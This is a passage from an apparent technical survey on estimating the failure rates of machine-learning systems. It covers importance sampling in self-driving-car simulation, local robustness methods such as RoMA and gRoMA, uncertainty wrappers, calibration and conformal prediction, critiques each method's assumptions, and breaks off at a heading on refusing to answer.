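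Several of the same researchers have since proposed an independent safety test for self-driving cars. The test, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), combines accelerated traffic with a set of basic exercises, rather like a driving test. *Part II* (2026) applies it to Autoware, an open-source driving program, in a simulated copy of a Michigan test track. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 exercises. It had a collision in 79% of cases where a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user crossed away from a crosswalk. In simulated traffic it crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

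Importance sampling was hardly necessary at that crash rate, since about 33,000 miles of plain simulation would have produced 100 crashes. The test was more useful for finding faults. It showed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and the developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

### Failures that the sampler misses

Importance sampling is unbiased only if S(x) is above zero for every input that can cause a failure in use. In the earlier example, suppose that in another one in a million trips, the car crashes without hard braking, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true rate is two in a million. If the testers include hard braking in every run, they will never see the second kind of crash and will report one in a million. Further runs will make them more confident in the wrong figure.

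Making half the runs ordinary satisfies the condition but hardly helps. The 10,000 ordinary runs have about a 1% chance of including the second kind of crash, so in 99 out of 100 repetitions the testers will still report about one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. In the remaining repetition they will see a crash with a weight of about 2, 10,000 times the weight of the others, and the estimate will jump to about 101 in a million. The average over many repetitions is correct, but no single test gives a figure near the truth. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which deals with language models, calls this "under-coverage".

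Feng and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem in training. Their method collects training data with a fixed rule, under which the most threatening vehicle does something hazardous 1% of the time. To justify this rule, they also tried collecting data with the network they were training. If that network misses a dangerous manoeuvre, it won't collect the data that would reveal the omission, and the resulting test did underestimate the crash rate. They detected the error by comparing the result with millions of plain runs, which testers who need importance sampling usually lack.

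Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that remains valid even if the sampler misses some failures. They consider sets of starting conditions from which a machine should stay safe, such as the speeds and gaps at which a car can still brake in time. Engineers often compute such a set from a simplified model, so some of its members may fail in a more realistic simulation. The researchers first train a surrogate model to find a region R where failures seem to cluster. They then draw a share α of their samples from R and the rest from the operational profile:

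S(x) = α · R(x) + (1 − α) · Q(x).

Here R(x) is the probability of drawing x within that region. Because S(x) is never less than (1 − α) · Q(x), no weight can exceed W = 1 ÷ (1 − α). The usual binomial bound does not apply to weighted results, so they prove a different one. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability after N runs is at most

M + √(2V · ln(2/β) ÷ N) + 7W · ln(2/β) ÷ (3(N − 1)),

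where M and V are the mean and variance of the weighted results.

The first test used a safe set computed for cars that brake at 8 m/s², but the simulated cars braked at only 3 m/s². About 0.85% of the starting conditions led to a collision. The new bound approached this figure faster than the binomial bound did. Its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of runs, instead of 1/√N. The second test simulated a small four-rotor aircraft that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, the new bound was 1.38% and the binomial bound was 1.43%, compared with a true rate of about 1.37%.

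Neither failure rate is very low, and for much rarer failures the last term of the formula dominates. At 95% confidence it is at least 8.6/N, which is larger than the 3/N that the rule of three gives for plain tests without a failure. In the hard-braking example, 20,000 runs give an estimate of one in a million, but the guaranteed bound is about 860 in a million. Such a bound has to allow for failures outside the suspected region, and 10,000 ordinary runs without a crash cannot rule out a crash rate of one or two in 10,000. To claim a rate of one in a million, engineers therefore need a separate argument that their sampler covers all the important ways of failing.

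### Does the simulator match the road?

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they agree on average with plain runs of the same simulator. An error in the simulator affects both equally. Suppose testers correctly estimate one crash in a million simulated trips, but the simulator omits low sun, which blinds the real camera and causes an additional crash once in 100,000 trips. The real crash rate is then 11 times the estimate. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, but not the weather.

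Engineers cannot easily check a simulated crash rate against the real one, because measuring the real rate would take the hundreds of millions of miles of driving that simulation was meant to avoid. They can instead compare events that are common enough to count both in simulation and on the road, such as near misses or crashes between human drivers. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of human crashes, simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles and real drivers in Michigan crashed 3.00 times.

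This close match may partly reflect tuning. In the simulator, each driver has some chance of briefly overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles, and Liu and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the probabilities of such errors until the simulated crashes resembled those in real statistics. A match with crash records not used for tuning would be stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues also had no real data with which to compare the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights. Even a perfect model of human drivers would not show whether simulated camera images match real ones.

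In June 2026 the United Nations adopted global rules for fully automated vehicles, according to the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* explains that manufacturers must combine evidence from simulation, test tracks and roads, and show that their test environments are credible. To support this, in October 2026 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506, a specification for assessing a simulation environment's performance, development and use.

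The scope published by ISO (2026) covers open-loop tests, in which the driving system's outputs do not affect its later inputs, and closed-loop tests, in which they do. It excludes validation of individual models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics. A manufacturer that simulates fog only as an even haze would therefore need separate evidence that its camera model is adequate.

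## What do tests around single inputs show about a whole class?

Testers can take one labelled photograph of a stop sign, alter it slightly a thousand times, and count how often the network gets the altered copies wrong. The copies need no new labels, because a stop sign with a little noise is still a stop sign. *Local robustness* is how rarely slight changes to one input make the output wrong. Safety claims concern whole classes of inputs, however, so engineers need a way to estimate the failure rate for stop signs in general from tests around a few hundred photographs.

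### Any error, or how many?

Researchers usually define "slightly" by letting each pixel change by at most a fixed amount, ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.04 lets each pixel become up to 0.04 lighter or darker.

The older form of local robustness is all or nothing: a network is robust around an image if no allowed change causes an error. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed measuring the share of allowed changes that cause an error:

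Σ F(x) · L(x),

summed over all the altered images x. F(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, as before, and L(x) is the probability with which the testers generate x. This is the formula for the failure probability p, with the testers' L in place of the operational profile Q.

Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in a car's path. Such a network will almost certainly make errors on slightly changed versions of some images. It would count as "not robust" under the all-or-nothing test whether one change in ten caused an error or one in a billion.

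Many papers count a change to an input as harmless if the label stays the same, even if that label was already wrong. As Dong and colleagues point out, a classifier that labels every input "dog" is perfectly robust in that sense. Calculating a failure rate requires comparing each output with the correct label.

Engineers can prove the absence of errors or estimate their share by sampling.

| | Formal proof | Sampling |
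|---|---|---|
| If no error turns up | Certainty that the region contains none | An upper bound on their share, at a stated confidence |
| If an error turns up | One example, with no sign of how common errors are | Examples and an estimate of their share |
| Access needed | The network's structure and weights | The ability to run the network |
| Cost | Can grow exponentially with the network's size | Grows in proportion to the cost of one run |

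Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, say exact proofs are practical only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. Approximate methods can handle larger networks, but they fail to certify some images around which the network is robust.

Sampling works for networks of any size, but it can easily miss rare errors. By the rule of three, testing 1,000 altered copies without finding an error shows only that errors make up less than about 0.3% of the allowed changes. Webb and colleagues therefore use multilevel splitting, described in the previous section. They score each copy by subtracting the network's score for the right label from its highest score for a wrong one. Splitting would run forever if there were no errors, so they stop once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum. They then treat the error rate as negligible and report zero, which does not prove that there are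 no errors.

An attacker would look for the worst change, so keeping the share of harmful changes small offers little protection. The share is more relevant to accidental changes, such as those caused by a scratched lens.

### From small cells to a failure rate

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combined local error rates into an overall failure rate. Dong and colleagues, mostly the same researchers, later extended the method to images and robots.

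Their main example comes from a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the network must give it one of two labels, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the square into cells so small that all the points in a cell should have the same correct label. The closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the researchers used cells with sides of 0.004. This gave 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.
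2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, q_i. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the data by kernel density estimation and multiplied its height at the centre of the cell by the cell's area. They then refitted the curve to random resamples of the data to see how much q_i varied.
3. Estimate the error rate in each cell, p_i, by running the network on random points from the cell. With n points, the variance of this estimate is about p_i(1 − p_i)/n.
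4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the products.

If E stands for the mean of an estimate and V for its variance, the overall failure probability has

E[p] = Σ E[q_i] · E[p_i]

V[p] = Σ (E[p_i]² · V[q_i] + E[q_i]² · V[p_i] + V[q_i] · V[p_i]).

The second formula follows from the definition of variance as the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. If q_i and p_i are independent, the mean of (q_i · p_i)² is (E[q_i]² + V[q_i]) · (E[p_i]² + V[p_i]). Multiplying this out and subtracting (E[q_i] · E[p_i])² leaves the three terms in the sum. Adding the variances of different cells also requires the cells to be independent of one another. The upper bound at 97.5% confidence is then E[p] + 1.96 · √V[p].

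The researchers applied the method to the Siemens data and to two other artificial data sets.

| Data set | Error rate on test data | Estimate from cells | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In every case the upper bound is below the error rate on ordinary test data. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the networks being very robust. But if the test data come from the operational profile, the error rate on them is itself an estimate of p, and a 97.5% upper bound should rarely fall so far below it.

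The stated uncertainty is probably too small, but not by enough to explain the gap. For the Siemens example, the paper lists a variance of 0.000004, which matches the bound only if it is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%. The cells are also not independent. The smoothing spreads each data point over a distance of about 50 cells, so neighbouring estimates of q_i tend to err in the same direction. Even if all 62,500 estimates did so, the standard deviation would be at most √62,500, or 250, times as large, and the bound would rise to about 0.7%. Both bounds are well below 1.8%, so the method's other assumptions are more likely to be the cause.

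### Cells that nobody has labelled

Zhao, Huang and colleagues list six assumptions.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The data come from the operational profile | Developers often balance their training data |
| Inputs with different correct labels are some minimum distance apart, and the data reveal that distance | New data may contain a closer pair |
| All inputs in a cell smaller than that distance have the same correct label | The true boundary may run through a cell |
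| The network beats random guessing in every cell | It may be consistently wrong in some region |
| Inputs spread evenly within a cell | Real variation, such as changing light, may favour some inputs |
| All the estimates are independent | Neighbouring cells share data |

The researchers guard against one of these failures. If a cell contains data points with different labels, they set its error rate to 100%.

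They admit that the first assumption may not hold, but it is fairly easy to relax. Step 2 uses only the inputs, not their labels, so engineers can replace a balanced training set with raw recordings from operation.

The fourth assumption is more troublesome. If a cell contains no data, its correct label is unknown, so the researchers run the network on random points from the cell and treat its most common answer as correct.

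Suppose the true label of an empty cell is "red", and the network outputs "green" at 90 of 100 points. The vote sets the cell's label to "green", so the estimated error rate is 10% when the true rate is 90%. If the network output "green" everywhere in the cell, the estimated error rate would be zero. With two labels, the estimate for an empty cell cannot exceed 50%. This could explain why the bounds fell below the test error, although the published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from empty cells.

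When there are more than two labels, a network can do better than random guessing in a cell and the vote can still be wrong. With ten labels, a network that is right at 20% of the points does twice as well as chance, but if it gives the same wrong answer at the other 80%, the vote will pick that answer.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues recognise that the vote fails in regions where the network does very badly, and suggest paying people to label such regions, though someone would have to find them first. A cautious engineer could instead count every empty cell as a failure, but when cells are very small, most are empty, so most would count as failures.

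### Images and robots

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. Even splitting each pixel's range in half would divide the space of 28-by-28-pixel images into 2^784 cells, or about 10^236.

Dong and colleagues therefore use the compressed features mentioned earlier, 8 per image for handwritten digits and 16 for small colour photographs, to estimate how common each image is. They then convert the features back into a clean image and measure the error rate among slightly altered copies of it. Since they can afford to test only k of these small regions, they pick them at random and estimate

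p ≈ Σ w_i · p_i ÷ Σ w_i,

where w_i is the estimated frequency of region i.

This adds a seventh assumption, that nearly all the uncertainty comes from the choice of regions. The variance formula also divides by k − 1, however uneven the weights are. If one of 100 regions had 90% of the total weight, the estimate would depend almost entirely on that region, but the formula would still divide by 99.

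For images, the estimated failure rates were higher than the test error. On the colour photographs, the 2021 version of the method estimated a failure rate of 23.4%, while the error on ordinary test images was 8.5%. Altered copies are harder to recognise than the originals. If the network will be used only on images like the originals, 8.5% is the better estimate.

Dong and colleagues also tried the method on two robots. The first was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. They removed images that showed more than one object, although a vehicle inspecting equipment would presumably encounter such scenes. Weighting by frequency made little difference because the images were about equally common. The estimated failure rate fell after *adversarial training*, in which developers train a network on images altered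 to make it fail.

The second robot was a real wheeled vehicle that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. The estimates stabilised as the researchers sampled more regions. But adversarial training lowered the network's average precision (a standard score for object detectors) on unaltered images from 0.98 to about 0.81. The researchers warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. The two studies show that engineers can carry out the calculation for a working robot. They don't test the estimates' accuracy, which would require comparing them with failures counted on later missions.

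Later work has found the same conflict between accuracy and robustness. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models. Training against the worst possible changes also made models more robust to random ones, but less accurate on unaltered images. Methods aimed at random changes preserved more accuracy but gave less protection against the worst changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise proposes training networks to withstand most changes instead of all of them. A model with a high robustness score can therefore fail more often on ordinary inputs, so engineers need to measure both robustness and accuracy on those inputs.

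### RoMA

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, try to estimate rare errors from only about a thousand altered copies of an image. They look at how close each copy came to causing an error and extrapolate. Their method has five steps:

1. Make random altered copies of an image, changing each pixel by at most ε.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
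3. Test whether these confidences follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
4. If they do not, replace each confidence c with (c^λ − 1)/λ, where software chooses λ to make the results as close to normal as possible, and test again. Statisticians call this the Box–Cox transformation. If the second test also fails, return no result.
5. Calculate how much of the fitted curve lies above a chosen threshold, such as 60% confidence, after transforming the threshold in the same way.

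In their worked example, Levy and Katz made 10,000 copies of one photograph. The highest confidence in a wrong label averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 was about 1.74 standard deviations above the average, and 4.1% of a normal distribution lies above that point. They therefore report a robustness of 95.9%.

Levy and Katz hardly needed the fitted curve here. If 4.1% is right, about 400 of the 10,000 copies crossed the threshold, and they could have counted them. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. The network outputs any label that it gives more than 50% confidence, so an average of 0.499 for a wrong label means that it mislabelled roughly half the copies or more. Levy and Katz ignore errors made with less than 60% confidence because they expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when confidence is low, so the 95.9% is meaningful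 only if the system gives that warning.

Before the confidence scores were transformed, they were normally distributed for fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images. Even after the transformation, RoMA returned no result for about 18% of the images in one experiment and 10% in another. The published averages leave these images out, so they overstate robustness if the network is less robust around the omitted images.

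### gRoMA and the average over a class

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends the method from single images to all images with the same correct label, such as "cat". It runs RoMA on 100 images and averages the scores. In a test with ten labels, the averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. The aeroplane images all showed one model, the Airbus A320-200, so that score may not apply to other aircraft.

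gRoMA skips images that the network gets wrong before any alteration, so these scores are not success rates. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 93.7%. Even if 0.5% of alterations to the images it got right caused errors, the failure rate over all altered images could be nearly 7%.

To limit the error in each average, the researchers use Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent scores all lie within a range of width w, the chance that their average is wrong by t or more is at most

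2 · exp(−2nt² ÷ w²).

A robustness score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so w is 1. With 100 images and a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives a bound of 1.21, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Reaching 95% confidence with the same margin would take 738 images.

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz obtain error probabilities below 0.16% by using a narrower range, five standard deviations either side of the average. They estimate this range from the scores, assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution. But Hoeffding's inequality requires a range that is certain to contain every score. Suppose the network fails on every altered copy of 1% of cat photographs, perhaps those of black cats at night. A sample of 100 photographs has a 37% chance of including none of them. The scores would then look uniformly high, and the estimated range would exclude the scores of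 the photographs on which the network fails. Making more copies of each sampled photograph would not help.

The margin is also large compared with the error share being estimated. A score of 99.52%, give or take 5 points, allows an error share of up to about 5.5%. In one example, Levy and Perl, who propose a regulatory certificate based on these tools, use a target of one failure in a billion. For a margin that small, Hoeffding's inequality would require more than 2 × 10^18 images.

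### Checking RoMA against exact counts

In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that keeps dividing a region of inputs until it can prove that each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Adding up the unsafe pieces gives the exact share of errors. On six small artificial networks, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact figures. RoMA took about eight minutes per network, while Exact Count took between 3.5 minutes and an hour and was faster on two of the six.

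The researchers also tried networks of about 300 neurons that steer unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Exact Count had not finished any of these after 24 hours. RoMA gave robustness scores between 97.2% and 99.2% in under 16 minutes, but their accuracy is unknown because there are no exact figures to compare them with. The agreement within 1% covered only the artificial networks, although Levy and Perl's summary gives the impression that it covered collision-avoidance networks.

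In those artificial networks, between 10.6% and 95% of inputs caused an error. Rates that high can be estimated without a fitted curve. If 10% of inputs cause errors, counting the errors in 1,000 random inputs will typically give an estimate within about one percentage point of the true rate. The comparison therefore hardly tests RoMA's extrapolation. Being off by one percentage point is also minor when the true rate is 10%, but if the true rate were one in a million, the estimate would be off by 10,000 times the true rate.

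For rare errors, RoMA's estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve beyond the largest sampled value. Suppose 99.9% of altered copies give wrong-label confidences that average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the remaining 0.1% hit a weak spot and give a confidence of 0.9. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 37% chance of missing the weak spot. A sample that missed it would look normal, and the threshold of 0.6 would be ten standard deviations above the average, so RoMA would estimate an error probability below 10^-23 when the true probability is one in a thousand.

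Testing whether the data look normal can't rule this out, because the test uses only the sample. The rule of three gives a much looser bound of 0.3% for the same 1,000 copies, but it is valid whatever the shape of the curve. Multilevel splitting doesn't assume a shape either, though it too can miss an isolated weak spot.

### Text that does not fit the curve

Levy, Ashrov and Katz also applied RoMA to two versions of a small language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When they replaced words with others of similar meaning, the confidence scores followed a normal distribution for 82% of the sentences with one version and 75% with the other.

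Typing errors were harder to analyse. The researchers replaced single letters with other letters, and the confidences did not follow a normal distribution even after transformation. They calculated scores anyway from a sample of 500 sentences and got 94.44% and 93.94%. Because a sentence has a limited number of possible single-letter errors, they could also test every one in all 1,821 sentences. The exact scores were 94.61% and 93.84%, within 0.2 percentage points of the estimates. But about 5% to 6% of the typing errors changed the result, so this comparison shows little about rare errors either.

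When the fit fails, Levy and Perl suggest either testing every possible change or switching to a kind of change for which the fit works, such as replacing whole words. Testing every change is often practical for typing errors, since a sentence of 100 letters has only 2,500 single-letter substitutions. Switching to word replacements gives a guarantee about synonyms, which doesn't cover typing errors. A simpler option is to count failures in a random sample of typing errors and use the binomial bound, treating each sentence as one trial.

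### Random noise and real variation

All these results depend on L, the way the testers alter an input. Most image experiments change every pixel independently, but real changes, such as a passing cloud darkening a whole scene, affect many pixels together.

Changing every pixel independently almost never brightens or darkens the whole image noticeably. The colour photographs in these tests each consist of 3,072 numbers. If testers change each number at random by up to 0.04, the increases and decreases nearly cancel out, so the average brightness typically changes by only about 0.0004. A rise of 0.01 would be 24 standard deviations from the average. Brightening every pixel by 0.04 is an allowed change, but random sampling would in practice never test it, so a network could score almost 100% and still fail whenever the light changed slightly.

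Other everyday changes fall outside the allowed region. If a camera moves enough to shift the image by one pixel, the pixels along the edge between a white sign and a dark background may change by almost the full brightness range, far more than 0.04, though a person would hardly notice.

The methods allow changes other than independent noise. Webb and colleagues let testers choose any distribution of changes, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues say that it should ideally reflect natural variation such as lighting. Levy and Perl sketch how this might work for the camera of an emergency braking system. They would estimate separate failure rates for glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, and weight each rate by how often that condition occurs on the road. They offer this as a proof of concept and leave trials on a deployed system to future work. Those trials would have to compare the artificial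 glare with photographs taken into the sun.

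## Can a system estimate its chance of error on the input in front of it?

A car approaching a junction has to act on the image its camera has just taken. The stop-sign network from the earlier example misses 10% of signs in fog, but that figure combines 4% in thin fog with 40% in dense fog. Using the 10% figure for every foggy image would underestimate the chance of a miss in dense fog and overestimate it in thin fog.

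A fixed network's output for a single image is either right or wrong, so strictly speaking the image has no failure probability between 0 and 1. An estimate such as 4% is a failure rate over a narrower group of inputs that resemble the current one. Engineers can form such groups in several ways while a system is running, and the guarantees depend on the method.

### Confidence scores and calibration

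The simplest source of an estimate is the network itself. Most classifiers give every possible label a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, and output the label with the highest score. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) warn in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* that most of these scores are not probabilities, although they look like them. The scores come from a model fitted to its training data, so the chosen label's score tends to be too high on new inputs.

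A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the inputs to which it gives 80% confidence, it should label 80% correctly, and the same should hold at every other level. To check this, testers group the results by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented test of 10,000 images:

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Labelled correctly |
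|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 6,000 | 99.5% | 98% |
| 90% to 99% | 2,000 | 96% | 90% |
| 70% to 90% | 1,000 | 80% | 70% |
| Below 70% | 1,000 | 55% | 45% |

This network is overconfident in every row of the table. In the top row, it fails on 2% of the images instead of the 0.5% that its scores imply, four times as often. Engineers can correct the scores by replacing 99.5% with 98% and doing the same for the other rows. The corrected scores are still averages. If a few of the 6,000 images show dense fog, the network may fail on many of the foggy ones despite its high confidence.

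Calibration alone does not make an estimate useful. The network is right on 88.3% of all the images, so a program that gave 88.3% for every image would be perfectly calibrated and would never distinguish a safe input from a risky one. The *Brier score* measures both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the result, counting an error as 1 and a correct output as 0, so lower is better. It has three parts:

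Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability.

Variance is p(1 − p), where p is the overall error rate. Resolution measures how well the estimates separate risky inputs from safe ones, and unreliability measures how badly calibrated they are.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany take the job of estimating errors away from the network. Kläs and Sembach introduced the *uncertainty wrapper* in 2019. It is a separate program that treats the model as a black box and estimates its chance of error from observable conditions. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how to build one:

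1. Choose conditions that affect the model and that the system can measure during operation, such as rain, blur or distance.
2. Fit a decision tree to test results. The tree asks a series of questions, such as "Is it raining?", and sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, with similar error rates.
3. Run new examples from the operational profile through the tree, count the errors in each leaf, and calculate an upper confidence bound on its error rate.
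4. During operation, find the leaf for the current input and output its bound.

Suppose 500 of the new images fall in the leaf "no rain, sharp image", and the network mislabels two of them. The observed error rate is 0.4%, and the binomial upper bound at 95% confidence is 1.25%. Another leaf, "heavy rain, blurred image", has 200 images and 30 errors, which gives a bound of about 20%. For each input, the wrapper would output the bound for the leaf that input falls in.

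A tree with eight levels of questions can have 256 leaves. At 95% confidence, about 13 of the bounds could be too low, so the IESE researchers use higher confidence levels. At 99.9%, the bound for the first leaf rises to 2.2%. A leaf with 200 images and no errors would still have a bound of 3.4%, so a low bound requires a lot of data.

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested wrappers on series of images taken as a car approached German traffic signs. They added artificial rain, haze, dirt and other defects in realistic combinations. The network mislabelled 7.89% of single images. When they instead used the most common label so far in each series, the error rate fell to 5.57% on average over ten images, and to 3.69% at the tenth.

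The wrapper also used the number of earlier frames that agreed with the current answer and the certainty estimated for those frames. The lowest bound it gave on the chance of error was 0.72%, at 99.9% confidence, and 65.9% of cases received that bound. Its Brier score was 0.0356, compared with 0.0526 for always predicting the overall error rate.

They also tried multiplying the uncertainties of successive frames, as if errors were independent. Three frames with a 5% chance of error each would then all be wrong only one time in 8,000. In the test, this method was badly overconfident, because the same haze or dirty lens affects every frame.

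The 0.72% bound may be too low. The researchers calibrated the wrapper on only 392 approaches to a sign, reusing each with 28 combinations of defects. An assessor who counted each approach as one trial could not get a 99.9% bound below 1.7%, even with no errors. The different defects add some information, and the wrapper showed no measurable overconfidence on 392 other approaches, so the best figure probably lies between the two bounds.

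The medical wrapper has a similar weakness. Jöckel and colleagues used it with networks that identify types of blood cell, and added up the uncertainties of individual cells to get upper and lower limits on the share of each type in a sample. They calibrated it on about 2.3 million cells from only 33 donors, all healthy, so the limits may not hold for a patient whose blood is abnormal.

Another drawback is that estimates jump at the boundary between leaves, so a pedestrian at 14.9 metres may get a very different estimate from one at 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother methods on simulated street scenes, and all five were much more overconfident than the plain tree. The simulator supplied the exact weather, but a real car would depend on a rain sensor. The bounds would then hold only if the sensor made the same kinds of mistakes in the calibration data as on the road.

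A Bayesian network can be used instead of a tree to model how such conditions influence one another and the system's performance. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) builds one from a hazard analysis and demonstrates it on the object detector of an automated parking system.

### Conformal prediction

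A wrapper attaches an error bound to one answer. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed, instead outputs a set of labels that is likely to include the correct one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the most common version:

1. Take n labelled examples that the model did not see in training.
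2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct label. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, and find the score that ranks (n + 1)(1 − α) from the bottom, rounding up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new input, work out the score that each possible label would have if it were correct, and output every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

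With 99 examples and a miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.83, the system outputs every label to which the model assigns at least 17% confidence. For a speed-limit sign to which the model assigns 62% for "30", 25% for "50" and 9% for "80", the system outputs "30 or 50".

The new input's true label also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the new input is just like the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set includes the true label. In general, if no two scores are equal, the chance that the set includes it, called the *coverage*, satisfies

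1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The proof does not depend on how good the model is. A bad model still achieves the coverage, but with sets too large to be useful.

The proof requires the examples and the new input to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one operational profile are exchangeable, but summer examples followed by a winter input are not, nor are frames from a few videos followed by a frame from a new video. If only the frequencies of different inputs have changed, engineers can reweight the examples, much as they reweight old test results.

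The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the coverage from a single calibration set is typically between 88% and 92%.

The guarantee also does not apply separately to the sets that look most certain. For example, a system might output every label for half of its inputs and a single label for the other half. If 10% of the single labels are wrong, overall coverage is 95%, but a driver who relies on a single label faces a 10% miss rate, twice the stated 5%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking coverage separately for small and large sets.

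### Rare conditions and rare labels

Good overall coverage can hide very poor coverage in a small class of inputs. If 3% of images are foggy, coverage of 98% in clear weather and zero in fog gives 95% overall.

Coverage can also fall well below the target for individual labels. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) calibrated a classifier on 50,000 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, with a target of 90%. Overall coverage was 89.8%, but the prediction sets included "water jug" for only 50.8% of the images that showed one, compared with 99.2% for "flamingo". In medicine, the label with low coverage could be brain haemorrhage, which is rarer than concussion and much more dangerous.

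One remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each label, using only examples of that label. The system does not know the true label of a new input, so it compares each candidate label's score with that label's threshold. This guarantees the target coverage for every label, but it needs at least 1/α − 1 examples of each, which is 19 for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%. With fewer examples of a label, its threshold is infinite and the system has to include that label in every set.

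Even 19 examples give an erratic result. The threshold is then the highest of the 19 scores, and there is a 13.5% chance (0.9^19) that its coverage is below 90%. Coverage would be below 90% for about six of the 43 types of traffic sign in Hawkins's example.

Ding and colleagues reduce the number of calibration examples needed by grouping labels with similar scores and giving each group one threshold. This guarantees coverage for each group but not for each label in it. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tries to predict thresholds for labels with no calibration examples. The researchers tested this on common labels whose examples they had deleted, and the improvement vanished when they adjusted the data to resemble labels that are actually rare. They acknowledge that no procedure can guarantee coverage for an individual label without examples of it.

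Engineers can also calculate separate thresholds for conditions such as fog and clear weather. This is simpler because the system can observe the weather before it answers.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, consider a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The patient would like a prediction that is reliable for people exactly like them. But predicted ranges with 95% coverage over all patients could miss the true value for every patient under 25, provided coverage was above 95% for older patients.

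Earlier work by Vovk and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman had proved that no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage for each individual patient without assumptions about the distribution of the data. If measurements such as weight vary continuously, the data will almost never include another patient with exactly the same values. Patients with those values could therefore respond quite differently from everyone else without the data showing it. A method that allows for this must give ranges with infinite expected length.

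Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to weaken the guarantee to 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Misses then affect at most 0.5% of patients, and even if those patients all belonged to one such subgroup, they would make up at most 5% of it. The resulting ranges are very wide, but the researchers prove that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions.

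Guarantees become practical when engineers name the groups in advance, as with the leaves of a wrapper, or when they assume that similar inputs have similar outcomes. That assumption is reasonable for patients' responses to many drugs but doubtful for neural networks, because a tiny change to an image can change their output.

Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, found that uncertainty wrappers gave the most reliable error estimates for single answers. For sets of labels, a combination of wrappers and conformal prediction adapted best to the difficulty of each input.

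### Refusing to answer

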